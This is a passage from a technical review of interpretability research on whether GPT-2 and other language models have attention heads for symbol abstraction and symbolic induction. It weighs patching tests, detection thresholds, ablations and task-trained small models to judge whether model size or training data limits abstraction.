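
However, they found no consistent representation for "previous" and "next". Some of these prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week. Others asked for the letter or word before or after an asterisk in an arbitrary string, so the answer depended only on position, as it does in the identity rule task. The representations grouped by list or format rather than by relation.

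Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the comparison to four models, adding Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, and to seven kinds of task. Among the top 20 heads for each kind of vector, at most four were the same in any model. The researchers also added the vectors to prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, when Llama-3.1 70B had to respond to "salty":

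| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Concept vectors promoted the same English word for each type of prompt, but these vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching did not identify their heads. The most abstract representations therefore did not contribute the most to the models' answers.

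Opiełka and colleagues argue that function vectors lack two properties that Yang and colleagues require of symbols. A symbol should be represented in the same way whatever it stands for, and it should point to content stored elsewhere instead of containing it. This argument does not necessarily contradict the claim that function vector heads perform symbolic induction, because Yang and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the prompt format, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the format. A head could represent role A identically for every token between carets and still represent it differently in a multiple-choice question.

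Neither study by Opiełka and colleagues tested a model with fewer than seven billion parameters, so their results do not show how abstract the function vectors in GPT-2 or the small Pythia models are. Wessel's patching between prompts with different tokens suggests that even the weaker kind of abstraction is incomplete in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

Yang and colleagues found symbolic induction heads directly in GPT-2, so there is no need to infer them from function vectors. Symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2 remain an open question, and the usual function vector score is little help because it is computed by patching the last position of the prompt, not the third item of each example. When Yang and colleagues computed function vector scores at the third items in Llama-3.1 70B, the scores correlated at 0.47 with symbol abstraction and only 0.06 with symbolic induction. They infer that symbol abstraction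 heads first summarize each example and that symbolic induction heads then combine the summaries. Computing function vector scores at the third items in GPT-2 and Pythia would test whether small models also summarize individual examples.

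## Whether symbol abstraction heads are absent from GPT-2 or too weak to detect

Yang and colleagues do not claim that GPT-2 lacks symbol abstraction heads, only that its results are "more equivocal" than those of the other three families. Still, the results suggest an argument for absence:

1. If GPT-2 had abstraction heads strong enough to matter, the patching test would have revealed them.
2. The test revealed almost none in any of the four GPT-2 models.
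3. GPT-2 also does poorly on the identity rule task, as one would expect of a model without these heads.
4. GPT-2 therefore lacks them.

The first premise is open to dispute because the test patches one head at a time. The second is a published result. The third is open to dispute because a model can fail the task at a later stage, when it applies the rule or retrieves the token.

### A similar mechanism in GPT-2 Small

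The other explanation is that GPT-2 has heads that register roles, but their effect on this task is weak or scattered. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of them, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

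Wang and colleagues found that the process begins at the second "John". Two "duplicate token heads" attend from there to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the word after it. All four appear to pass on the position of the first "John". Four "S-inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 then carry that position to the end of the sentence, where "name mover heads" use it to copy "Mary" rather than "John".

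The three names can come in the order Mary, John, John or John, Mary, John, so the heads have to detect whether the third name matches the second or the first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the heads' signal as detecting whether a sentence has the form ABB or BAB. Symbol abstraction heads make the same distinction at the third item of an ABB or ABA example.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the first four heads carry a position or a name. When they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a different position, the model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. The S-inhibition heads carry both position and name information. *MIB* (2025) cites a regression that predicts the model's preference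 from the two signals, with a weight of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name.

The duplicate token heads also attend to earlier occurrences of the same token in sequences of random tokens, so their matching does not depend on names. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to have heads that find a matching token and pass on its position, which is most of what a symbol abstraction head does.

The evidence does not establish that this mechanism is symbol abstraction, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues did not verify in the weights how the heads copy a position. If the heads record where the match occurs in the whole prompt, that record will differ between two examples of the same rule, but a role must be the same in both. Second, the sentences never require the model to learn a rule from examples, because the answer is always the name that occurs once.

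GPT-2 Small could therefore have heads that identify matches at the third items but no later heads that use those matches to choose between ABA and ABB. The causal mediation score measures only a head's effect on the answer, so it would be zero for the heads that identify matches. Besides being absent or too weak to detect, symbol abstraction heads may therefore be present but unused in this task.

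### How small an effect the test could detect

A calculation with an assumed spread illustrates how sensitive the test can be. Suppose the researchers score a head on 200 prompts and its score has a standard deviation of 0.1 from one prompt to the next. The standard error of its average score is then

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.007$$

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each head must pass at a significance level of about 0.05/144, or 0.00035. Its average score must therefore be about 3.4 standard errors above zero, or about 0.024. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, the threshold is 3.9 standard errors, or a score of about 0.028. The permutation test sets its threshold differently, but the result should be similar if the heads' scores have similar spreads.

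The strongest abstraction head in Gemma-2-2B scores about 1.6. A head with a fiftieth of that effect would score 0.032, above both thresholds. Chance variation would still push it below the threshold in about one in eight searches of GPT-2 Small and more than one in four searches of GPT-2 XL.

The published scores suggest that the real thresholds were about this size. In GPT-2 Large, a head with an average score of about 0.04 passed. In GPT-2 Small, the head that scored about 0.10 for ABA did not pass. It probably averaged about 0.05 over both rules, which suggests a higher threshold than in the example. Doubling the assumed spread to 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.048, which is still only a thirtieth of the score of Gemma's strongest abstraction head.

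The first premise therefore holds for a single strong head. Unless split tokens put the patches in the wrong places, GPT-2 almost certainly has no head whose output at the third items affects its answers as strongly as that of Gemma's best abstraction head. Li and Webb found three abstraction heads in a task-trained model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions, so the absence isn't due to the model's size.

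### Why raw scores mislead across models

Comparing raw scores can make GPT-2's abstraction heads look stronger or weaker than they are, because the scores depend on each model's logit scale and on how many heads perform the abstraction. The strongest abstraction head scores 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.4 in Qwen2.5 72B. By raw score alone, GPT-2 Medium would have more than a third of the abstraction strength of a model that solves the task almost perfectly.

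Dividing the top abstraction score by the top symbolic induction score in the same model removes some of this distortion. The ratio is about 3% in GPT-2 Medium and 50% in Qwen2.5 72B, a gap of about 15 times. Between GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2-2B, the correction instead narrows the gap, from 11 times in the raw scores to less than six times in the ratios.

| Family | Top abstraction score as a share of top symbolic induction score, smallest model first |
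|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0%, 3%, 1%, 0% |
| Gemma-2 | 19%, 21%, 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 163%, 25%, 50%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1 | 17%, 58% |

The ratio does not rise steadily with size. Among the three newer families, it is highest in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and lowest in the largest Gemma-2 model. Even so, the highest GPT-2 value is less than half the lowest value in the other families.

The ratio is also rough because it comes from the tops of color scales and each figure depends on just two heads. In Wessel's results for Qwen3-4B, it rises from 23% with one example in the prompt to 67% with ten, mostly because the top symbolic induction score falls. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) had a related problem when comparing two kinds of ablation damage in small models. A few ablations did so much damage that every linear rescaling he tried mostly reflected the larger of the two terms. No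 rescaling makes scores from different models fully comparable, but the gap between GPT-2 and the other families is so wide that it is unlikely to come from differences in score scale alone.

### Effects spread over many heads

The test can miss an effect that many heads share. Suppose a total effect of 1.6, the score of Gemma's strongest abstraction head, were divided equally among heads that each fell below the example's thresholds. This would take at least 67 heads in GPT-2 Small (nearly half of its heads) but only 58 in GPT-2 XL (less than 5%). A tenth of that effect could go undetected in GPT-2 Small if seven heads shared it, but it would change the odds of the expected answer by only about 17%, so it would rarely affect which answer the model gives.

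This arithmetic assumes that the heads' effects add up, and they often don't. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effects of ablating a model's five strongest induction heads and, separately, the other heads in their group. In four models, the two effects summed to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction for patching. Replacing the whole attention output of one layer shifted a model's preference by 0.188, while the two heads with the clearest individual effects shifted it by 0.063 each, which sums to only two thirds of the layer's effect.

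There is also evidence that models divide some functions among heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into simpler learned units, about 25% of which are spread across several heads. But it describes induction as an exception that mostly occupies single heads. It is unknown whether symbol abstraction also mostly occupies single heads or is spread across several.

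The models that Sabry and Belz trained allow a comparison across sizes because they share a design and a source of training text. The highest token induction scores were close to 1 in the models with 130 million and 500 million parameters, but well below 0.5 in the model with one billion. The two larger models both have 30 layers, but the largest has 24 heads per layer and the middle one has 16. Sabry and Belz suggest that copying may spread over more heads in a wider model, which would lower each head's score. They call this speculative and add that MLPs may also take over some of the copying.

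The ablations show that a lower peak does not mean that a model relies less on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring induction head from every layer and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with examples in the prompt. The table gives the results for the models trained only on natural text:

| Parameters | Layers and heads per layer | Change after removing top induction heads | Change after removing random heads |
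|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 12 × 12 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 500 million | 30 × 16 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | 30 × 24 | −19.5% | −4.0% |

The largest model, with one billion parameters, lost more accuracy than the middle-sized one, although its best heads scored much lower. Someone who looked only for high scores would have underestimated how much the largest model depends on these heads.

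This result makes an undetected effect more plausible in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, than in GPT-2 Small, the smallest. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, about as many as the model in which scores fell. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same as the 130-million-parameter model, in which a few strong heads did most of the copying. If abstraction behaves like copying, the idea that it is spread across many weak heads is a poor explanation for why abstraction heads were not found in GPT-2 Small.

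But redundancy can hide heads even in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Patching one head at a time can miss redundant heads too. If four heads all carry role A and a patch changes one to role B, the other three still push the output toward the original answer.

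### Patching a model that fails the task

Another objection is that a model that ignores the examples in the prompt will give the same answer whichever roles they contain, so a patch at the third items would not change its answer. Poor performance would then be a reason to distrust the null result, although the argument for absence treats poor performance as evidence that the heads are missing.

However, GPT-2's preferences are not fixed, since patches at the last position shift them strongly, with top symbolic induction scores between 2.4 and 4.8. This is only a partial reply, because the patches take effect after the point at which GPT-2 may have failed to use the examples. They don't show that the roles in the examples can change the model's answer.

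The filter for usable prompts requires a probability of at least 0.9 for the correct answer. If Yang and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, it may have left far fewer than 200 pairs. With 20 pairs and the spread assumed earlier, the thresholds rise to about 0.08 in GPT-2 Small and 0.09 in GPT-2 XL. The test could still detect an effect one-fifteenth the size of Gemma's, but GPT-2's small ABA traces would be close to the limit.

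A high probability is also a demanding standard for a small model. On the name sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name an average probability of only 0.49, although it almost always preferred that name to the other one. The probability must therefore have been below 0.9 on at least 45% of the sentences. The model can have a reliable mechanism for a task and still fail the filter on many of the task's prompts.

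The random tokens may also make the task harder for GPT-2. Lines such as "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" are unlike most of its training data, and it might follow the same rules better with names or common words. The duplicate token heads still match random tokens, so any difficulty probably arises later, when the model has to combine several examples. Repeating the search with patterns of familiar names would test whether the random tokens matter.

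GPT-2 Small usually prefers the right name in ordinary sentences, but it makes more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives away a bottle of milk. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The model seems to depend heavily on which name has occurred twice, which is a simpler cue than a role that it can carry from one example to another.

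### Roles or repetition

The few GPT-2 heads that passed the abstraction test did so only for ABA, and a tendency to repeat the latest item could produce that result. In an ABB example, the third item repeats the one just before it. If a head marks such immediate repeats, patching its output into an ABA prompt would insert that mark at the third item of all ten examples. This could make the model more likely to repeat the latest item in the unfinished line. In "ks ^ ixe ^", that item is "ixe", which is also the answer the test expects if the head represents an abstract role.

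The reverse patch removes one head's mark from the examples in an ABB prompt. If other heads also mark immediate repeats, their output preserves the tendency to repeat, so the answer barely changes. This would produce a trace for ABA and none for ABB, as in GPT-2. But several weak heads that represented role B would produce the same asymmetry, so the traces don't favor either explanation.

In larger models, attention heads that follow repetition can affect a model's answers to pattern-completion problems without being the source of its representation of the pattern. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as AAABAAA, which B completes. In Llama-3.1 70B, they ablated the 130 heads whose attention most closely followed the repeated items. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points,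 but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads 100% of the time. None of the 17 models is as small as GPT-2 XL, so the result is a reason to interpret the traces cautiously but doesn't show what they are.

Longer patterns such as ABCA and ABCB would separate the two explanations. Neither contains an immediate repeat, so a head that only marks immediate repeats should score zero when patched between them, but a head that represents the role of the last item should still have an effect.

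The traces also do not grow with model size. The strongest ABA score is 0.24 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, which has more than four times as many parameters. An early form of a mechanism that strengthens with scale might be expected to score higher in the larger model. However, GPT-2 XL also has about three times as many heads, and the mechanism could be spread across more of them, which would lower the top score. The top abstraction score also falls from 5.2 in Qwen2.5 7B to 0.4 in Qwen2.5 72B, although both solve the task. The lack of growth is therefore weak evidence that symbol abstraction heads are absent from GPT-2. Spreading cannot explain the whole series, though, because GPT-2 Small has the fewest heads and its top ABA score is also only 0.10.

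### What GPT-2's symbolic induction heads could be using

GPT-2's symbolic induction heads score high, but the model has no strong abstraction heads to supply them with roles, so either the roles come from elsewhere or the scores measure something other than roles.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the heads only track the last token. Averaging over the two directions of patching should cancel the effect of such a head. For example, a head that adds 1 to the logit of the latest item scores −2 in one direction and +2 in the other.

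The two scores cancel even if the head copies more strongly under one rule. For example, strengths of 1 under ABA and 3 under ABB give scores of −4 and +4. The scores fail to cancel only if the same output has a different effect in the two prompts, which can happen because later layers are not linear. An average of 2.4, GPT-2 Small's top score, would require one direction to outweigh the other by 4.8, for example with scores of −1 and +5.8. Averaging therefore makes it unlikely that the strongest heads merely track the last token. Publishing their separate scores for each direction would settle the question, because a head that carries a role should score above zero in both.

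Averaging does not exclude a head that carries the position of whichever token the model already finds more probable. If GPT-2 does not use the rule and assigns "ks" a higher probability because it is the more common token, it will answer "ks" both in the ABA prompt, where "ks" comes first, and in the ABB prompt, where it comes second. Both answers are correct, so the pair can pass the filter. A head that carries the position of "ks" outputs "first" in one prompt and "second" in the other. Patching its output between the prompts in either direction then shifts the model toward "ixe", so the head scores as a symbolic induction head even though it carries no information from the examples.

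There is no direct evidence that this happened, but GPT-2 Small is known to pass positions between heads on the name sentences. The problem would hardly affect Gemma-2-2B or the larger models, which answer nearly every prompt correctly and so leave little room for this kind of selection. Scoring every pair, whether or not GPT-2 answered it correctly, would test for the problem. The pairs in which GPT-2 preferred "ixe" would give negative scores and cancel the positive ones, so any high scores that remained would have to come from the examples.

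If the scores do reflect roles, the abstraction test may have missed their source, because it patches only attention heads, and only at the third items. GPT-2 could compare the items one token later, at the line break that ends each example, or it could compare them in its MLPs. Yang and colleagues ran a broader search on Llama-3.1 70B that covered MLPs and every position. Such a search could detect either possibility, but they report none for GPT-2.

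Two further tests would help to show whether the heads are absent or too weak to detect. One is to train a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using GPT-2's residual stream at the third items and line breaks, then test it on new tokens. The other is an intervention that Li and Webb use on their models. They average the residual stream at the third item over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts, then add the difference between the averages at every layer of a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the opposite rule's answer. Because the intervention changes the whole stream, it would reveal a role that many heads or MLPs supply together.

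If the decoder failed, GPT-2 would probably lack the roles, at least in a form that carries over to new tokens. If the decoder succeeded but swapping the roles changed nothing, GPT-2 would contain information about roles that it does not use for this task. If the decoder succeeded and the swap also worked, GPT-2 would have the abstraction, but it would be too spread out for a search of single heads to find.

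## Whether the limit lies in model size or in training data

Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion parameters, has robust symbol abstraction heads, but GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, does not. Size may explain this, but the two models also differ in design and training. Researchers have begun to separate these factors by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they can change the data without changing the model's size or design.

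### How GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B differ

The table compares the designs, using the dimensions that Wessel lists for Gemma-2-2B:

| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 48 × 25 | 26 × 8 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,600 | 2,304 |
| Dimensions per head | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Separate for each head | Shared by pairs of heads |
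| Position of a token | Learned vector for each position | Learned vector for each position | Rotation of queries and keys |

The last row may matter for symbol abstraction. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so a head that attends to the 13th token can pass on its position. Gemma-2 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their match reflects the distance between two tokens, as Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. This method does not rotate the values.

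In the identity rule task, each complete example is six tokens long, so the first items of successive examples are at positions 1, 7, 13 and so on. The third item is always four tokens after its match in an ABA example and two tokens after it in an ABB example. Gemma's heads can respond to those distances directly. If a GPT-2 head copied absolute positions, later layers would have to map positions 1, 7 and 13 to "first item". Nobody appears to have tested whether this difficulty explains GPT-2's results.

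OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on much less text than Google used for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-2's text came from web pages, while Gemma's included code and scientific articles as well. Models may learn roles particularly well from code, since a programmer can give a variable almost any name as long as the same name recurs in the right places. Gemma's vocabulary is also several times larger than GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

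Google also trained Gemma-2-2B by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities a larger model gives to every possible next token. In ordinary training, it learns only from the token that came next. If the larger model could already complete abstract patterns, its predictions would have helped the smaller one learn to do so. Gemma-2-2B might therefore have heads that a model of its size would not develop from the same text alone.

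These differences are why the comparison by Yang and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of size.

### Symbol abstraction heads at GPT-2 Small's size

Li and Webb trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same width as GPT-2 Small, but started from random weights and used only identity rules instead of GPT-2 Small's training text. Their models have 86 to 94 million parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small. The difference comes from the table of token vectors, which has about 39 million parameters in GPT-2 Small. The table is much smaller in their models because the artificial vocabularies have only 100 or 10,000 tokens.

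Each prompt contains one complete example and the first two items of another, written with four different random tokens and no separators, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe".

Li and Webb then applied the main tests from the study of Llama-3.1 70B. Three heads, all in one early layer, had the expected effect in the patching test at the third item. These heads attended from the third item to its match, and their outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differed.

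The three heads have 64 dimensions each, like those of every GPT-2 model, so neither GPT-2 Small's size nor the size of its heads prevents symbol abstraction, at least on a task this simple.

### How the training data affect abstraction

Li and Webb varied the training data to find out what makes a model learn roles. They measured how often swapping the role flipped the model's answer (the flip rate), and say they did this when each model first reached 95% accuracy.

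| What varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | Near 0% |
| | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% |
| | 100 tokens | 5% |
| | 500 tokens or more | Near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | None | 98% |
| | All | Near 0% |

The result for 200 prompts is the least informative. Models trained on so few prompts memorized them and failed on new ones, so a low flip rate only confirms that they had not learned the task.

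The models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%. Li and Webb conclude that these models relied on simple token statistics instead of roles. They may have been able to do this because a small vocabulary allows few distinct examples. With 50 tokens, there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different tokens and two rules, which gives 4,900 possible examples. The training set contains two million prompts, so each example appears about 400 times, and a model could learn separately which rule each one follows. Each example appears about 100 times with 100 tokens and four times with 500. With 10,000 tokens, about 99% of the possible examples never appear, so a model must compare the tokens in some way to handle new ones.

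The ten-rule models learned longer patterns as well as more rules. Their patterns had five items, such as ABCBA and AABAB, while the two-rule models learned only ABA and ABB. A pattern with three different items also allows many more examples, since 100 tokens can fill A, B and C in 970,200 ways. The jump from 5% to 95% may therefore come partly from the longer patterns being harder to memorize.

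In the last series, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. Li and Webb swapped these roles in the test prompts. When every token was tied to one role, models with a 100-token vocabulary did well on prompts like those in training but failed on the swapped ones. Models with larger vocabularies passed the swapped test whatever share of tokens was tied to one role. Models therefore seem to learn the shortcut of linking tokens to roles, instead of the rule, only when the vocabulary is small.

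The paper's curves for this experiment come from models with a 100-token vocabulary, but the vocabulary experiment gives a flip rate of 5% at that size. The 98% in this series therefore probably comes from a later point in training or from a larger vocabulary.

### Longer training and a much smaller model

When Li and Webb kept training the models with 50 or 100 tokens, the low flip rates rose sharply, long after accuracy had leveled off. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later learns a rule that works on new data, but these models already did well on new prompts before they learned the roles.

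A model that solves a task without symbol abstraction might acquire that ability with more training on the same data. This complicates comparisons between models trained for different lengths of time, even if the models and text are otherwise identical.

Li and Webb also trained a model with two layers, two heads per layer and 0.53 million parameters on the 50-token version. It needed more steps than the GPT-2-sized model to reach 95% accuracy, but its flip rate at that point was already 96%, compared with 0% for the larger model. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity to store the statistical shortcut, so it has to learn the roles from the start.

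On this task, extra parameters made it easier for a model to avoid abstraction. This may not hold for general text, but it is evidence against the assumption that abstract mechanisms appear only in large enough models. Li and Webb do not report analyzing individual heads in the small model, so its high flip rate is evidence that it represents roles, but not that it has symbol abstraction heads.

### Role representations without attention

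The distinction matters because Li and Webb also found a high flip rate in a network that has no attention heads. It has four blocks of ordinary artificial neurons, with 17 million parameters, and receives the whole prompt as one long vector with a fixed place for each token. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100%. The network needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

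Li and Webb also removed three features of the transformer one at a time, to see whether any was essential:

| Change to the transformer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| One matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| A small neural network in place of the query–key product | About 90% |

They conclude that varied data, not the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The evidence is good for role representations on this task but weaker for symbol abstraction heads, because a high flip rate can arise without any heads. The design may also matter more for natural text, where sentences vary in length. The network without attention accepts at most 16 tokens and would need a different input layer for a longer prompt.

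A second task gave similar results. The model reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, and has to answer "tall". It seems to mark each name and its trait with a shared label, such as "first pair". Swapping the labels changed the answer to the other trait in 23% of cases with the smallest vocabulary and in nearly all cases with larger ones. Fixing each token as either a name or a trait lowered this rate from 100% to 44%, a much smaller drop than in the identity rule task. The network without attention again reached 100%, this time with eight blocks.

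### Why these results may not carry over to GPT-2

Li and Webb's models infer the rule with symbol abstraction heads. The larger pretrained models apply the rule with symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, but Li and Webb's models apply it differently. At the last position, their early layers store the two items of the unfinished line in separate sets of dimensions, one for each role. If the rule is ABA, the middle layers rotate these dimensions so that the first item is where the final layers read the answer. No rotation is needed if the rule is ABB.

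Li and Webb checked this account with linear decoders. They trained a decoder on ABA prompts to tell whether a particular token was the correct answer, then tested it on ABB prompts, and repeated this in the other direction. The answer is always the token in role A in ABA prompts and the token in role B in ABB prompts, so the test showed whether a decoder had learned to detect the role or the answer. The decoders followed the role in every case when they used activations from the first five of the 12 layers, and the answer in every case when they used activations from the last five. The change took place in the two layers between.

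Pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, has the later stages but almost no symbol abstraction. The training task may explain why Li and Webb's models lack the later stages. Each training prompt contains only one complete example, so the models never have to find a regularity across several. Li and Webb suggest that models may need more varied rules, and prompts that leave the rule uncertain, to develop the other two kinds of head, but they have not tested this.

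The single example also makes the abstraction easier because it always occupies the first three positions of the prompt, so "first item" and "position 1" mean the same thing. A head that copied the absolute position of the match could pass all of Li and Webb's tests, but it would not represent a role in a prompt with several examples.

GPT-2 Small's duplicate token heads appear to copy positions in this way when they process repeated names. The three heads that Li and Webb found may therefore be more like these heads than like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B. Training models on prompts in which the example can start at any position would help settle this. If the three heads still gave the same output for every ABA example, they would represent a role in the stronger sense.

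The experiments also give some idea of how much data a model needs when all of it is relevant. With 10,000 distinct tokens, the transformer reached full accuracy after about 20,000 steps of 24 prompts each, or fewer than three million tokens of text. Pretrained models are trained on far more text than that before they form even token induction heads. If GPT-2 lacks robust symbol abstraction heads because of its training data, the content of the text may matter more than the amount. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a larger collection of text will usually contain more of the rare passages in which abstraction helps predict the next token.

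None of this shows that general text would teach a model of GPT-2 Small's size to use abstract roles. A model trained on identity rules can use all its parameters for them, but one trained on general text also has to learn spelling, grammar and facts, and it can predict most sentences well without tracking arbitrary roles. With only 124 million parameters, it might never develop a head for symbol abstraction, even if a larger model trained on the same text would. In that case size would still be the limit, even though the heads need very few parameters.

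### Other meanings of "symbolic" in task-trained models

Other researchers have reported "abstraction heads" and "symbolic heads" in even smaller models, but they use the terms differently. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained models on strings of digits that follow eight-item templates. For example, 12312312 and 45645645 both follow ABCABCAB. Each prompt contains four strings with the same template, and the main test is to predict the last digit of the fourth. They kept a fifth of their 1,806 templates out of training, so a model had to work out unfamiliar templates from the prompt.

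All five runs of a three-layer model reached about 98% accuracy or more. Four of the five runs of a two-layer model reached 96% or more, and the other stopped at about 60%. A one-layer model never learned the task, although it had more heads per layer than the others. Al-Saeedi and Härmä give no parameter counts for these models, which are 128 dimensions wide, but Li and Webb's two-layer model of the same width has about half a million parameters.

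Al-Saeedi and Härmä's "abstraction head" attends from each digit to the place in an earlier string that corresponds to the next digit. This pattern resembles that of a symbolic induction head more than that of a symbol abstraction head, which compares items within one example. The evidence is also weaker, because it is limited to attention patterns from selected prompts, without patching or ablation. Each string has eight digits and a separator, so a head that always attended eight tokens back would attend to the corresponding place in the previous string without representing the template. With the list of digits at the start of the prompt, some models solved the task without such a head.

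Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, study two kinds of attention head. A head is positional if its attention would stay on the same places after the earlier tokens in a prompt were shuffled, and symbolic if its attention would follow the tokens to their new places. These definitions come from the 2025 paper on positional and symbolic attention, which used them to score the heads of Gemma-2-2B and several other models.

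This meaning of "symbolic" is very different from Yang and colleagues'. A token induction head counts as symbolic under the shuffling test because it finds a particular token wherever that token occurs, even though it represents no abstract role. The test also measures only where a head attends, whereas symbol abstraction heads differ from ordinary copying heads mainly in the information they carry.

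The models in the 2026 study have 12 layers, one head per layer and a width of 128, or roughly 2.4 million parameters if their MLPs have the usual proportions. The researchers trained them on two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, each number is how many places to step back, and the path ends at a letter. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters, and the second letter of one pair matches the first letter of the next pair on the path. The path ends at a pair such as "C2".

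The model trained on the number puzzle developed both positional and symbolic heads, while the one trained on the letter puzzle developed only symbolic heads. Since the two models had the same design, the difference must come from the training data. The kind of head also affected how well each model handled inputs longer than the 17-token sequences used in training. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the number model hardly worked beyond its training length.

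The researchers also derived an explanation for the gap. For a head to choose reliably, the best match must score clearly higher than the second best. In their mathematical construction of a positional head, the margin between these two scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens, so doubling the length cuts the limit to a quarter. The corresponding limit for a symbolic head can shrink much more slowly. If the heads that Li and Webb found depend on absolute position, they might fail in longer prompts for a related reason, but nobody appears to have tested this.

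### Simpler heads in models of different sizes

Families of pretrained models allow a more direct test of size, because their members learn from the same text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In most of them, token induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which make "Friday" more likely after "Thursday", formed at about the same time. Name mover heads, which copy the correct name in sentences about Mary and John, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

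On the name sentences, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned more slowly, following curves more like that of Pythia-160M. By the end of training, every model except Pythia-70M tended to reach about the same performance on each of the study's four tasks.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for an equation that predicts when token induction heads form. They fitted it to 35 models, using the number of passages in each training step ($B$), the length of each passage in tokens ($C$) and the number of parameters. Only the number of parameters had no significant effect. Without it, the number of training tokens at which the heads form follows

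$$N \propto B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$$

According to this equation, doubling the number of passages per step raises the required number of tokens by about 55%, and doubling their length raises it by about 30%. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed values is 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

The content of the text also affected induction heads, which became stronger when more passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. When passages were 16 tokens or shorter, the heads did not form within the billion tokens of training. Token induction thus depends on how often it helps predict the training text, just as role representations do in Li and Webb's experiments.

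Models of similar size can also form these heads at different times. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia-1B with OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection of web text. Groups of induction heads had formed in Pythia-1B by about 6 billion tokens, but in OLMo-1B they appeared only between the checkpoints at 10 and 23 billion. The two models also differ in design, including the number of heads per layer, so the training text may not fully explain the delay.

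### Why simpler heads do not settle the question

These findings make it less likely that symbol abstraction needs a large model, but they concern heads that small models were already known to have. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even the smaller Pythia models could learn. A head that forms only in large models would be unlikely to appear in such a study, because small models couldn't learn the tasks that require it.

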